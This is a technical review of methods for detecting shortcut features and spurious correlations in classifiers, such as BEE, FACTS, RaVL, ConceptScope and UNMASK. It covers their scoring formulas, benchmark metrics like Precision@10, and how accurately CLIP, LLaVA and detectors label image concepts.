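Before ranking concepts, BEE filters out words that refer to a class. Llama 3.1 first removes mentions of the class from each phrase, so if dogs are a class, "a golden retriever with a bone" becomes "bone". A second filter uses WordNet, a dictionary that organizes words by meaning, to remove narrower and broader terms, such as "pelican" and "animal" for birds. On ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues used only the WordNet filter. Neither filter is designed to remove parts of the objects in a class, so a phrase like "long beak" could remain and be mistaken for a shortcut.

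For each remaining phrase with vector c, and each class k with trained weights w_k, the score is

score(k, c) = w_k · c − (the smallest value of w_j · c over all classes j)

The dot product w_k · c measures how similar the phrase is to the class's weights. Suppose "bamboo" has a similarity of 0.20 to the landbird weights and 0.12 to the waterbird weights. Subtracting the lower similarity gives it a score of 0.08 for landbirds and 0 for waterbirds. The subtraction is a weaker safeguard with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because a phrase can be similar to hundreds of classes and still score high for all of them if its similarity to one other class is very low.

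BEE then sorts each class's scores from high to low, smooths the resulting curve and draws a straight line between its two ends. It keeps the phrases up to the point where the curve is furthest below the line. This avoids a hand-picked threshold, but the cut-off depends on the curve's shape, not on how high the scores are.

On Waterbirds, the method flagged "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds, and "water", "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds. On CelebA, it flagged "man" and "hat" for non-blond people and nothing for blond people.

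The score uses only the final weights, not how much training changed them. CLIP probably already places "firefighter" near "fire truck", so "firefighter" might score high even if ImageNet contributed nothing. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally separate CLIP's contribution from the dataset's. They think the dataset matters more, partly because the concepts they found also mislead networks that never used CLIP.

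### Peafowl and fire trucks

BEE linked "firemen" to the ImageNet class "fire truck". To test this link, Păduraru and colleagues used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the descriptions, then ran both sets through a CLIP model trained on ImageNet. They did the same for two other concepts.

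| Class in the picture | Added concept | Class linked to it | Correct without the concept | Correct with it | Classified as the linked class with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | Fire truck | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | Crossword | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | American lobster | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% |

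Without the added concept, the model never chose the linked class. The peafowl result is the most convincing because almost every mistake was the one BEE predicted. More than half of the Bernese mountain dog pictures got a label that was neither the dog nor the linked class, perhaps because the pictures also showed food and the model could give only one label. Testing pictures of a peafowl with people in a different uniform would have shown how much of the drop comes from adding any people.

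Other ImageNet classifiers also did worse on the peafowl with firemen. ResNet-50 recognized 30.1% of them, a large vision transformer 55.9% and a Swin transformer 81.5%, though all three recognized every peafowl without firemen. So the link is at least partly in the ImageNet data.

The size of the effect also depends on the images. The CLIP-based classifier labelled 10 of 20 images of a peafowl and a firefighter generated by ChatGPT-4o correctly, and labelled the other 10 "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues report similar figures for a small set of real news photographs.

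### Grouping a classifier's mistakes

Bias-to-Text, which compares captions of misclassified images, pools all of a class's mistakes. If a classifier fails on birds over water for one reason and on birds at sunset for another, the keywords will mix the two failures. Several methods therefore sort the images into groups, usually called slices, before anyone names the groups.

Domino, a 2022 method, groups validation images with a mixture model, using each image's CLIP vector, true label and predicted label. It treats the images as coming from a fixed number of overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread. To fit the model, Domino alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each cluster and recomputing the clusters from those estimates. One cluster might contain waterbirds in forests that the classifier labels as landbirds. Domino then looks for the phrases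 closest to that cluster in CLIP's embedding space.

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues) tested Domino on a harder problem built from the NICO++ image collection. Each of the six classes appears mostly in one setting, such as birds on grass or mammals among rocks. In the three versions of the dataset, about 75%, 90% and 95% of the training images follow this pattern. Every class has five kinds of counterexample, one for each of the other settings, and Domino was poor at separating them.

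An ordinary classifier's errors are not a very good guide to suspect concepts, because a large network can memorize the exceptions to a spurious correlation. On the 95% version, an ordinarily trained network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the training images that follow the correlation than on those that break it.

### Amplifying the shortcut

FACTS begins by training a classifier that relies on the shortcut as much as possible. It uses a very strong penalty on the size of the network's weights W:

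loss = classification error + λ‖W‖²

A large λ restricts the network to simple rules, and "birds are on grass" is simpler than a rule about the shapes of birds. If the network has learned only the setting, it will give the correct class a high probability for birds on grass and a low probability for birds over water. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore choose the λ that gives this probability the largest variance within classes, which requires no labels for the settings.

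On the 95% version of NICO++, the amplified network was 23 percentage points more accurate on the training images that follow the pattern, which made the exceptions easier to find. Ranking images by how little probability the network gave to their correct class produced an average precision of 0.31, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary network and 0.06 for a random order. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the exceptions come earlier in the ranking. The ranking still mixed many ordinary images in with the exceptions.

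FACTS then fits a separate mixture model with 36 clusters for each class. It uses the CLIP vectors and the amplified network's scores for all six classes, whereas Domino uses only the predicted label. FACTS names the clusters using captions and keywords, as Bias-to-Text does. For birds, the clusters with the lowest accuracy included "water" (21%), "sunset" (22%) and "trees" (33%). A cluster named "grass" had 100% accuracy.

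Amplification helps only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the class. If the shortcut were a small object in the corner, a restricted network might well learn the class instead. Yenamandra and colleagues include being easier to learn than the class in their definition of a spurious attribute, and they also assume that an image contains at most one such attribute.

ViG-Bias (2024) builds on FACTS. As Choi and Lim describe it, the method masks images using heat maps of the regions that most influenced a classifier's prediction. It then clusters the masked images, so that the clusters depend more on the regions the classifier used.

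### Tracing mistakes to regions

*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) divides each validation image into regions, computes an embedding for each region and clusters these embeddings instead of those of whole images. The method is for image-text models, such as CLIP, that have been fine-tuned on a specialized dataset. One cluster might consist of flowers from photographs of many different insects.

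RaVL then computes two numbers for each cluster. One is the influence score. To get it, RaVL takes the misclassified images that contain a region from the cluster and computes the share in which the region most similar to the model's wrong answer belongs to the cluster. It does this separately for each true class whose accuracy is lower when the cluster is present, and uses the highest share as the score. RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25.

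The performance gap compares accuracy with and without the cluster. For a class y it is

gap(y) = w × (accuracy on images with the cluster − accuracy on images without it)

where w is twice the share of the smaller of these two sets, so that w is 1 when the sets are equal in size. RaVL adds up the absolute gaps over all classes and ranks the clusters by the total.

Suppose the validation set has 100 beetles, 40 of them with flowers. The model recognizes 50% of the beetles with flowers and 90% of those without. The weight is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the gap is 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.32. If the flower was the region most similar to the wrong answer in 15 of the 20 misclassified beetles with flowers, the influence score is 0.75. Suppose the set also has 100 butterflies, 80 of them with flowers, and the model recognizes 95% of the butterflies with flowers and 55% of those without. Their gap is 0.4 ×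 (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.16, and the flower cluster's total is 0.48.

Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 models that they had trained on data with planted correlations, such as a red rectangle on pictures of one digit. On average, 61.8% of RaVL's top ten results were correct (Precision@10), compared with 21.2% for random guessing and 17.1% for Domino. The paper's main result, a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, is therefore relative to random guessing. The comparison is stronger on the 168 models that had learned their correlations most thoroughly, where RaVL reached 91.1%, the best other method 42.0% and random guessing 12.5%.

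### Data without counterexamples

Domino, FACTS, ViG-Bias and RaVL have the same weakness as Bias-to-Text. If no validation images break the correlation, the shortcut causes no mistakes and there is nothing to cluster. Amplification doesn't help either, because it works by separating images that break the correlation from the rest.

This could easily happen, since people often split one collection at random into training and validation images. Any pattern with no exceptions in the collection will have none in the validation set. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so an image of a peafowl among firefighters is unlikely to be one of them.

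ConceptScope and BEE can still work in this situation because they look for what accompanies a class rather than for failures. Păduraru and colleagues removed the counterexamples from Waterbirds, ran BEE, and used the concepts it flagged in training. They penalized the classifier whenever a flagged concept was more similar to one class's weights than to the other's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. The same penalty with random concepts unrelated to the classes gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right concepts. Group DRO, which needs examples from the rare groups, got 38.9%. On CelebA, however, BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

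BEE also examines only the weights of a simple classifier on top of CLIP, and a network with a different design may have learned something else.

### What Precision@10 measures

Most comparisons between these methods use Precision@10. Researchers plant shortcuts in a dataset, or choose a dataset with known ones, and then check whether a method can pick out images of each kind of exception. In the version that Yenamandra and colleagues use, let s₁ to s_n be the true slices, such as birds over water. For each true slice they take the ten most typical images of every cluster, calculate the share that belongs to the slice, and keep the best result:

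Precision@10 = average over the true slices s_i of (the highest share of s_i in any cluster's top ten)

If the best cluster for birds over water has seven of them in its top ten, that slice scores 70%.

For ConceptScope, which produces no clusters of mistakes, Choi and Lim take a feature that the method flagged as a shortcut for a different class and retrieve the ten test images that score highest on it. They then report the share of these images that actually have the attribute. In the figures below, the number after NICO++ is the percentage of images that follow the pattern.

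| Dataset | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| NICO++ 75 | 72.9% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 24.0% |
| NICO++ 90 | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24.0% |
| NICO++ 95 | 74.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 24.0% |

Yenamandra and colleagues report slightly different figures for Domino and FACTS, but the overall pattern is the same. Waterbirds and CelebA no longer separate the better methods, so only NICO++ is useful for comparing them.

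The table doesn't include the score expected by chance, which can be high. The NICO++ test set has 50 images of each class in each of the six settings, so ten random images of a class would score about 17% for any one setting. But FACTS takes the best result from 36 clusters per class, and the best of 36 random sets of ten would score about 45%. On Waterbirds, where half of each class's test images are exceptions, the best of 36 random sets would score about 80%.

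By this standard, FACTS's 55% to 61% is less impressive than it looks. ConceptScope's results are stronger, since it seems to try far fewer sets of images. Domino is harder to judge because its clusters can mix classes, which lowers the score expected by chance. Clusters can score lower than random sets if they form around something other than the setting, such as species. When Yenamandra and colleagues ran FACTS with CLIP vectors alone, it scored 38% on the 95% version, compared with 62% when it also used the amplified network's scores.

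Ten images are also a small part of a slice. When Yenamandra and colleagues retrieved as many images for each cluster as the true slice contains, FACTS found 34% of the slice on average and Domino found 15%. Anyone using either method to relabel or reweight all the exceptions would miss most of them.

### False alarms

Precision@10 measures whether a method finds each planted shortcut, but doesn't penalize it for anything else it flags. On NICO++, FACTS produces 216 clusters for 30 true slices, and the other clusters don't affect its score. Yenamandra and colleagues note that the measure doesn't test whether a method can separate the exceptions from ordinary images. They added a test of whether clusters made up mostly of exceptions come first when sorted by accuracy, and FACTS scored 0.97 out of 1. But that test also used NICO++, where the researchers knew which settings to look for and five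 sixths of the test images are exceptions.

An ordinary dataset may have few strong shortcuts but thousands of features that could be mistaken for one. Suppose a method checks 3,000 features for each class, and each class has one real shortcut. If the method always finds the real shortcut but also flags one in a thousand of the others, each class will get about four warnings, three of them wrong, and the method could still score 100% on Precision@10.

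ConceptScope flagged an average of 2.45 concepts per class in the real-world datasets that Choi and Lim examined. At that rate, it would flag about 2,450 in ImageNet. The few examples in the paper are plausible, but Choi and Lim don't report how many of the rest would mislead a classifier. BEE's three tests with generated images don't measure this either, because Păduraru and colleagues chose which concepts to test. Testing a random sample of flagged concepts, using pictures with and without each one, would give a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate.

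## How does a pipeline tell a shortcut from a genuine feature of the class?

Correlation with a class can't separate shortcuts from genuine features, because the features that define a class usually correlate with it most strongly. Kim and colleagues extracted words from captions and found that the word most strongly associated with cats in MetaShift is "kitty", with a coefficient of 0.96, while "bed", a planted shortcut, has only 0.32. For letter openers in ImageNet-Opener, the top word is "knife", with 0.52. A letter opener looks like a knife, so the captions were probably describing the object itself.

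Changing the threshold on the correlation coefficient doesn't separate shortcuts from genuine features. A minimum lets both through, and a maximum would discard the worst shortcuts, since a shortcut without exceptions correlates perfectly with the class. For example, every cat in MetaShift's training images is with a sofa or bed. If none of the dogs are, perfect labels for "sofa or bed" would have a coefficient of 1, the same as perfect labels for "cat".

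### Comparing the wording of concepts

Kim and colleagues start with GPT-3's list of proposed concepts and remove any whose wording resembles a flagged word from the captions. They measure resemblance with two text-embedding models, CLIP's text encoder and the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. This step does not check whether the flagged word describes the class or its surroundings.

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Surroundings that stayed on the list |
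|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 16, including "a palm tree", "a beach or ocean scene", "a perching posture" and "a green body color" | Not published |
| MetaShift | "leash", "a cat bed", "a cat toy" | "a litter box", "a food bowl", "a scratching post", "a person" |
| ImageNet-Opener | "a can", "a person", "a table", "knife", "opener" | "a kitchen", "a desk", "a mailbox", "a fridge", "a printer" |

The filter removed obvious shortcuts, such as the can and the beach, but it also removed a perching posture and a green body, which are properties of the bird. It probably removed "a perching posture" because the captions of landbirds often contain "perched" (0.50). Each bird's posture came from its original photograph, so it can't be part of the planted shortcut. The filter probably removed "a green body color" because of "green" (0.24), which could easily have come from descriptions of foliage.

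The concepts in the last column are the opposite mistake, kept because no flagged word was similar enough to them. They would do little harm if they were unrelated to the classes in these photographs, but the captions may have failed to mention them.

At least one of the remaining concepts seems to have mattered. Kim and colleagues looked at the concepts their finished classifier detected in every can opener it classified correctly. Four of these were not detected in every correctly classified letter opener: a round wheel blade, a bottle opener, a lever for opening cans, and a counter. The paper presents all four as typical visual attributes of can openers, but the counter is just a surface that a can opener is placed on.

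Small differences in wording also affect what the filter removes. It removed "knife" but kept "a knife-like shape", and it kept "wood material" even though "wood" was a flagged word. It removed "a person" from ImageNet-Opener but not from MetaShift, where "women" had a coefficient of 0.35 for dogs.

"Kitty" turned out to be harmless, but it still passes the 0.33 threshold. The filter removed nothing at that threshold, partly because Kim and colleagues had already deleted proposals that were too similar to the class names.

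This approach works as well as it does mainly because captions tend to include little about a bird's anatomy. A more detailed captioner might produce "a duck with webbed feet and a flat bill". "Webbed" and "bill" could then pass the threshold, and the filter would remove some of the most useful concepts for recognizing waterbirds. So more detailed captions could make this step worse while helping the pipeline find more shortcuts.

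### Covering up parts of the picture

ConceptScope finds concepts in CLIP's image vectors, then hides parts of the images to determine which concepts belong to a class. Choi and Lim define target concepts as those essential for recognizing the class, such as the shell for sea turtles. All other concepts are context, and a context concept that is unusually prominent in the class is a bias concept.

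For each image x of class y, the method makes two altered copies. One has the patches that activate concept c blacked out, and the other has everything except those patches blacked out. Two ratios, averaged over the images, then measure how much the concept matters:

necessity N(c, y) = average of P(y | x) / P(y | x without c)

sufficiency S(c, y) = average of P(y | only c) / P(y | x)

P is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the class name. Choi and Lim describe it as the model's confidence in the class, but it isn't a probability. The alignment score A(c, y) is the average of N and S. Choi and Lim compute this score from 128 random training images per class, and only for the 20 concepts most active in the class.

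In one example, an image from ImageNet's "freight car" class has a similarity of 0.25 to the class name. Blacking out the patches for "freight train" lowers the similarity to 0.20, and keeping only those patches raises it to 0.27. Necessity is therefore 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25 and sufficiency is 0.27 / 0.25 = 1.08, which gives an alignment score of about 1.17.

Blacking out the railroad tracks barely changes the similarity, so their necessity is about 1. Keeping only the tracks lowers the similarity. If it fell to 0.19, for example, the tracks' sufficiency would be 0.76 and their alignment score 0.88. Across several datasets, the average alignment score is 1.01 for target concepts and 0.87 for context concepts.

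Two thresholds turn these measurements into categories:

- A concept is a target if its alignment score is at least the class's mean score plus α standard deviations. Otherwise it is context.
- A context concept is a bias concept if its strength, meaning its average activation over the class's images, is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts.

Suppose a class has five context concepts with strengths of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.09. Their mean is 0.03 and their standard deviation is also about 0.03, so the cut-off is 0.06 and only the last is a bias concept.

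Choi and Lim choose α to give the cleanest split between high and low scores. On average over six datasets, this was α = 0, which sets the cut-off at the class's mean score. A clean split can still misclassify concepts. With α = 0, some concepts will score below the mean even if all 20 belong to the object.

Small parts of an object are particularly likely to be labeled as context. If the method blacks out a duck's webbed feet, CLIP can still recognize the duck from its head and plumage, so the feet have a necessity of about 1. The feet alone may not look much like a duck, which would make their sufficiency low. Their score would then be close to that of the railroad tracks, even though webbed feet are a genuine feature of ducks.

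The second threshold has a different problem, which is that it uses only one class at a time. If grass is prominent in photographs of both cats and dogs, it could be flagged as a bias concept for both, even though it wouldn't help a classifier tell them apart. ConceptScope reduces this risk by discarding features that are active in too many images, but a flagged concept may still have little or no correlation with the class.

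### When CLIP itself relies on the context

All of these scores come from CLIP, which may have learned the same shortcut. Suppose CLIP strongly associates sea turtles with beaches. Hiding the beach would then lower the image's similarity to "sea turtle", and showing only the beach would preserve much of that similarity. Both ratios would rise, and the method could count the beach as a target and so fail to flag it.

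Choi and Lim argue that the score resists such biases because it measures relative changes in similarity. This helps if CLIP overrates a class by the same proportion in every version of an image, but not if CLIP's score depends on the beach, because the ratios measure that dependence.

To test this, they cut 100 albatrosses out of Waterbirds images and pasted each onto an ocean and a forest. The average similarity to "albatross" was 0.281 with the ocean and 0.252 with the forest, so CLIP does favour the ocean. The alignment scores still separated the bird from both backgrounds:

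| Background in the image | Score for "seabird" | Score for "ocean" | Score for "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Forest | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

This shows that a mild preference doesn't necessarily disrupt the classification. But this is only one species, and CLIP seems to recognize it well from the bird alone. Oddly, "ocean" also scores slightly higher in the forest pictures, where there should be hardly any ocean to hide. A harder test would use classes that CLIP recognizes mainly by their surroundings.

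Choi and Lim also repeated the classification with CLIP models trained on three different datasets. The average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The categories are therefore less likely to depend on the quirks of one model. But all three models learned from web images and text, so they could easily share an association between turtles and beaches.

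### Editing the input to a trained classifier

Unlike these two methods, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests the text classifier that someone plans to use. Its main experiments use MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The experiments test two older language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), because earlier research had already identified some of their shortcuts.

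GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and proposes up to five patterns per batch, each with a line of Python code that checks for it. One rule, for example, returns true if the second sentence contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. The code gives the same answer every time, so this pipeline avoids most of the labelling errors that affect image concepts. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if it doesn't. On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after removing duplicates and broken rules.

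Ravuru and Srivastava next look for correlations in 5,000 examples, using Fisher's exact test with a correction for testing many patterns. They require each correlation to hold on a set-aside group of examples and to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. For example, negation words appear in 31.6% of contradictions and about 14% of other pairs. The odds are 0.316 / 0.684 = 0.46 and 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.16, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.9.

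A further filter excludes any pattern that appears in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the grounds that it is probably part of the label's definition. Such a limit can also discard the worst shortcuts. It nearly excluded "more than two words in common", which appears in 88.5% of entailments and later proved to have the largest effect of the ten patterns that the pipeline selected.

To find out whether a classifier depends on a pattern, GPT-4o edits examples to remove it without changing the correct label. One edit replaces "no one knows this construction style" with "this construction style is unknown". The Python rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without seeing the intended answer. The effect is

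Δp = average of (probability of the associated label after the edit − probability before it)

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if Δp is below −3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. By this standard, BERT exploits nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The table lists five of the patterns, and the changes it shows appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Δp (points) | BERT exploits it | RoBERTa exploits it |
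|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "never" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
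| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The argument is sound, but the row is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 pairs of original and edited examples, and they estimate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average drop was also similar to those for some of the confirmed patterns.

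The third row is better evidence. With 78 pairs, the drop was clear for BERT (p = 0.0025) and undetectable for RoBERTa (p = 0.91). Both models were given the same edited texts, so the edits alone can't explain the difference.

The test also depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had changed the correct label, usually to neutral. If a classifier responded to such a change, its probability for the old label could fall by nearly 100 percentage points. Five such drops in 50 edits could lower the average by almost 10 points, which is as large as several of the reported effects. The actual drop from these five edits is probably much smaller, because they were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

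HANS, a test set designed to catch classifiers that rely on word overlap, also provides some independent support for the results. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to depend less on the confirmed patterns, its accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%.

### Correlation, reliance and meaning

A feature can have a clear causal effect without being a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava formally define a spurious correlation as any attribute that changes the probability of a label. Under this definition, the word "excellent" in a favourable film review would count as spurious.

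They used two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, as a control. The statistical filter selected words such as "excellent" and "worst", with average odds ratios of about 5. The edits had almost no effect on BERT, with average changes of −0.3 and −0.7 points, and none of the 13 patterns they could test counted as exploited. They conclude that the test correctly rejects words that express what the task measures.

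BERT may still use those words despite this result. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the rest of the text still showed what the reviewer thought. An average IMDB review has 231 words, and removing "excellent" from a long favourable review should make little difference to any reasonable classifier. The experiment also used only one training run of one model.

The limits of the test are clearer on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where both models exploited all ten selected patterns. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points. Most people would call that a shortcut, since mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic. But the largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often what makes a comment toxic.

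The insult result may still reveal a weakness in BERT, which seems to be poor at recognizing toxicity without the usual insults. The edited comments were supposed to remain toxic, and the reviewer agreed that the label was still correct in 49 of 50 edits from this dataset. This is a reason to add examples of other kinds of abuse, not to train the classifier to disregard insults. The 67 points may also include the effects of other patterns, because the edits removed all the patterns in a comment at once.

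There are three separate questions about a feature: whether it is correlated with a label, whether a model relies on it, and whether it is part of what the label means. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Feature | Label or query | Correlated in the dataset? | Does a tested model rely on it? | Part of the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water background | Waterbird | Yes | Yes | No |
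| "Is" in the first sentence, "no" in the second | Contradiction | Yes | BERT does, with no sign that RoBERTa does | No |
| Black-and-white picture | "Expensive" | No | Yes | No |
| "Excellent" | Favourable review | Yes | No measurable effect | Yes |
| "Idiot" | Toxic comment | Yes | Yes | Often |

The black-and-white pictures come from the SPELUNKA experiment. The researchers chose them at random, so CLIP's bias towards colour must have come from its earlier training. An audit of the dataset alone could not have found this.

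The filter that Kim and colleagues use provides evidence only of correlation, and only when the captions mention the feature. ConceptScope is meant to judge meaning, but its alignment score measures what CLIP needs to recognize a class, which may differ from what the class's name means to a person. UNMASK measures a classifier's reliance on a pattern, but it tests one classifier at a time and only patterns that fit in a line of code. This rules out shortcuts based on topic or style, as the paper notes.

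An equivalent test for images needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the suspect feature. The BEE paper attempted this with peafowl and firemen. Changing only the background of a picture is often harder than rewording a sentence.

### When the answer depends on the use

Whether some features count as shortcuts depends on what the classifier is for. Birdwatchers use habitat to identify birds, and a large bird over the open ocean is more likely to be an albatross than one of the same shape over a forest. When Choi and Lim applied ConceptScope to MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it flagged trees and bird feeders as biases for birds. But someone sorting photographs from a garden camera might be happy for a classifier to use the feeder.

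In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water, so a water background multiplies the odds that a bird is a waterbird by 19. Suppose a bird pictured on water has a 20% chance of being a waterbird, judging by its appearance alone. The background raises the odds from 1:4 to 19:4, which is a chance of 83%. In the test set, half of each class is on water, so the background adds no information and the chance stays at 20%. The better answer is therefore "waterbird" for pictures like those in the training set and "landbird" for pictures like those in the test set.

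A classifier that uses habitat could therefore be more accurate in a field guide app, if users photograph birds in the same places as the people who took the training pictures. It would do worse on birds in a zoo or rescue centre. It would be especially unsuitable for a survey of whether a species is moving into new habitats, because it would tend to misidentify the birds that had moved.

The sea turtles in ImageNet are a similar case. A beach is useful evidence for sorting tourists' photographs but useless for an underwater camera.

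None of these three pipelines takes the intended use into account. UNMASK comes closest, because its prompts include a definition of the task, but a definition of "waterbird" wouldn't settle whether habitat should count. A user could supply the missing information by listing the conditions that will differ from the training data. For the habitat survey, that list would have to include the background, no matter how well it predicts the species in existing photographs.

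## How accurately do foundation models label concepts in images?

Checking whether waterbirds in a dataset usually appear on water requires labels showing which pictures contain water. Foundation models can provide these labels in four main ways, each with its own kind of mistake. Their measured accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

### Four ways to get a label

The cheapest label is a CLIP similarity, the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors E(x) for an image x and E(t) for a phrase t:

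s(x, t) = E(x) · E(t) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(t)‖)

Every phrase gets a score for every image, even if it names something that isn't there, so choosing a good cut-off for deciding whether a concept is present takes labelled examples for each concept. A single vector also represents the whole image, so a small detail may barely change the score. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that handle household objects, warns that a high similarity doesn't guarantee that a concept is present, and that it is especially unreliable for the state of an object or its position relative to another, such as bread inside a microwave.

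A multimodal language model can label almost any concept that can be put as a direct question, such as "Does the object have a curly tail?" These concepts include materials, states and positions. But if the model is only allowed to answer yes or no, it can't report that the tail isn't visible.

A detector looks for regions of an image that match a phrase and gives each one a confidence score. The label is "yes" if any region scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real objects but also produces more false detections. A detector also shows where the object is, which helps a person check the label. Detectors work better for things with clear edges, like cans and sofas, than for postures or textures.

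The last option is to caption the image and check whether the caption mentions the concept. This works best for the most striking things in the image, since captions leave out most of the rest.

| Method | Output | Works best for | Weak on | Work for each extra concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | A score with no natural cut-off | The main subject and the scene | Small details, states, positions | One text vector |
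| Yes-or-no question | Yes or no | Anything that fits in a question | Features that are out of sight | One question per image |
| Detector | Boxes with confidence scores | Separate objects | Textures, postures, moods | One search per image |
| Caption | A sentence | Striking objects and actions | Whatever the captioner omits | A search of the captions |

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score labels by precision and recall. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of images with a concept that the model labels as having it. Precision is the share of the model's yes labels that are correct. F1 combines the two:

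F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common the concept is. If a share π of the images have the concept, the true-positive rate is t and the false-positive rate is f, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A model with a true positive rate of t = 0.9 and a false positive rate of f = 0.1 has a precision of 90% if half of the images have the concept. If only 5% have it, the precision is 32%, because most of the model's yes labels come from the much larger set of images without the concept.

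A model that labels every image as having the concept has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the fraction of images that have it. Its F1 is 0.67 if half of the images have the concept and 0.18 if a tenth do. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore worse than labeling every image positive in the first case and better in the second.

### LLaVA's answers about birds

Kim and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, a 2023 model, on the Waterbirds training images. They asked it about the 112 CUB attributes and compared its answers with the human labels. On average, recall was 0.92, precision was 0.21 and F1 was 0.31. So LLaVA found nearly all the attributes that were present, but roughly four out of five of its yes answers were wrong.

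The 112 attributes fall into 28 sets of alternatives, such as wing colours or beak shapes. If a typical bird has one attribute from most of these sets, about a fifth of the correct labels are yes. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of about 87%, so LLaVA would have answered yes almost as often for absent attributes as for present ones. If only a tenth of the correct labels were yes, the rate would be about 38%. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over attributes.

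LLaVA also seems to have answered yes too readily about can openers and letter openers. It reported a "knife-like shape" in 98.5% of the letter openers and 90% of the can openers. Removing the background corrected many of its mistakes about wood, but lowered the rate for can openers only to 86%.

### A much better result on the same attributes

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three labelling models with human labels on three datasets. The comparison used the same 112 attributes for CUB, 39 for the faces in CelebA, and 42 for Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of a coloured object in a coloured room.

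| Model | CUB precision | CUB recall | CelebA precision | CelebA recall | Shapes3D precision | Shapes3D recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

On CUB, LLaVA's precision was 0.92, compared with 0.21 in the other study, but its recall was lower. It answered yes far too often in the other study and too rarely in this one. Several differences between the studies might explain this.

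The difference in prompts is probably the most important. Kim and colleagues asked whether "the object" had the attribute, without naming the bird. Debole and colleagues told the model the image's class, which for CUB is the species, before asking whether the image contained the attribute. The cleaned CUB labels describe the typical bird of each species, not the individual photograph. A model given the species name could therefore get the labels right from what it learned about that species in training, without using the photograph.

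The CelebA results fit this explanation. LLaVA did much worse there, and the class is only the person's gender, which reveals little about most of the attributes. But some of the attributes, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of opinion, so the drop may have other causes.

Debole and colleagues also recorded a no if the model still hadn't answered yes or no after they prompted it again. This would tend to raise precision and lower recall, which matches the direction of the difference, but the size of the effect depends on how often the model gave unusable answers.

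Debole and colleagues also used a different model, LLaVA-Phi3, which is much smaller than the other study's LLaVA-1.5-13B. Two models can easily differ in how often they answer yes, but there is no obvious reason for the smaller one to be better at recognizing birds. The images also differed, since one study used the original CUB photographs and the other used birds cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds.

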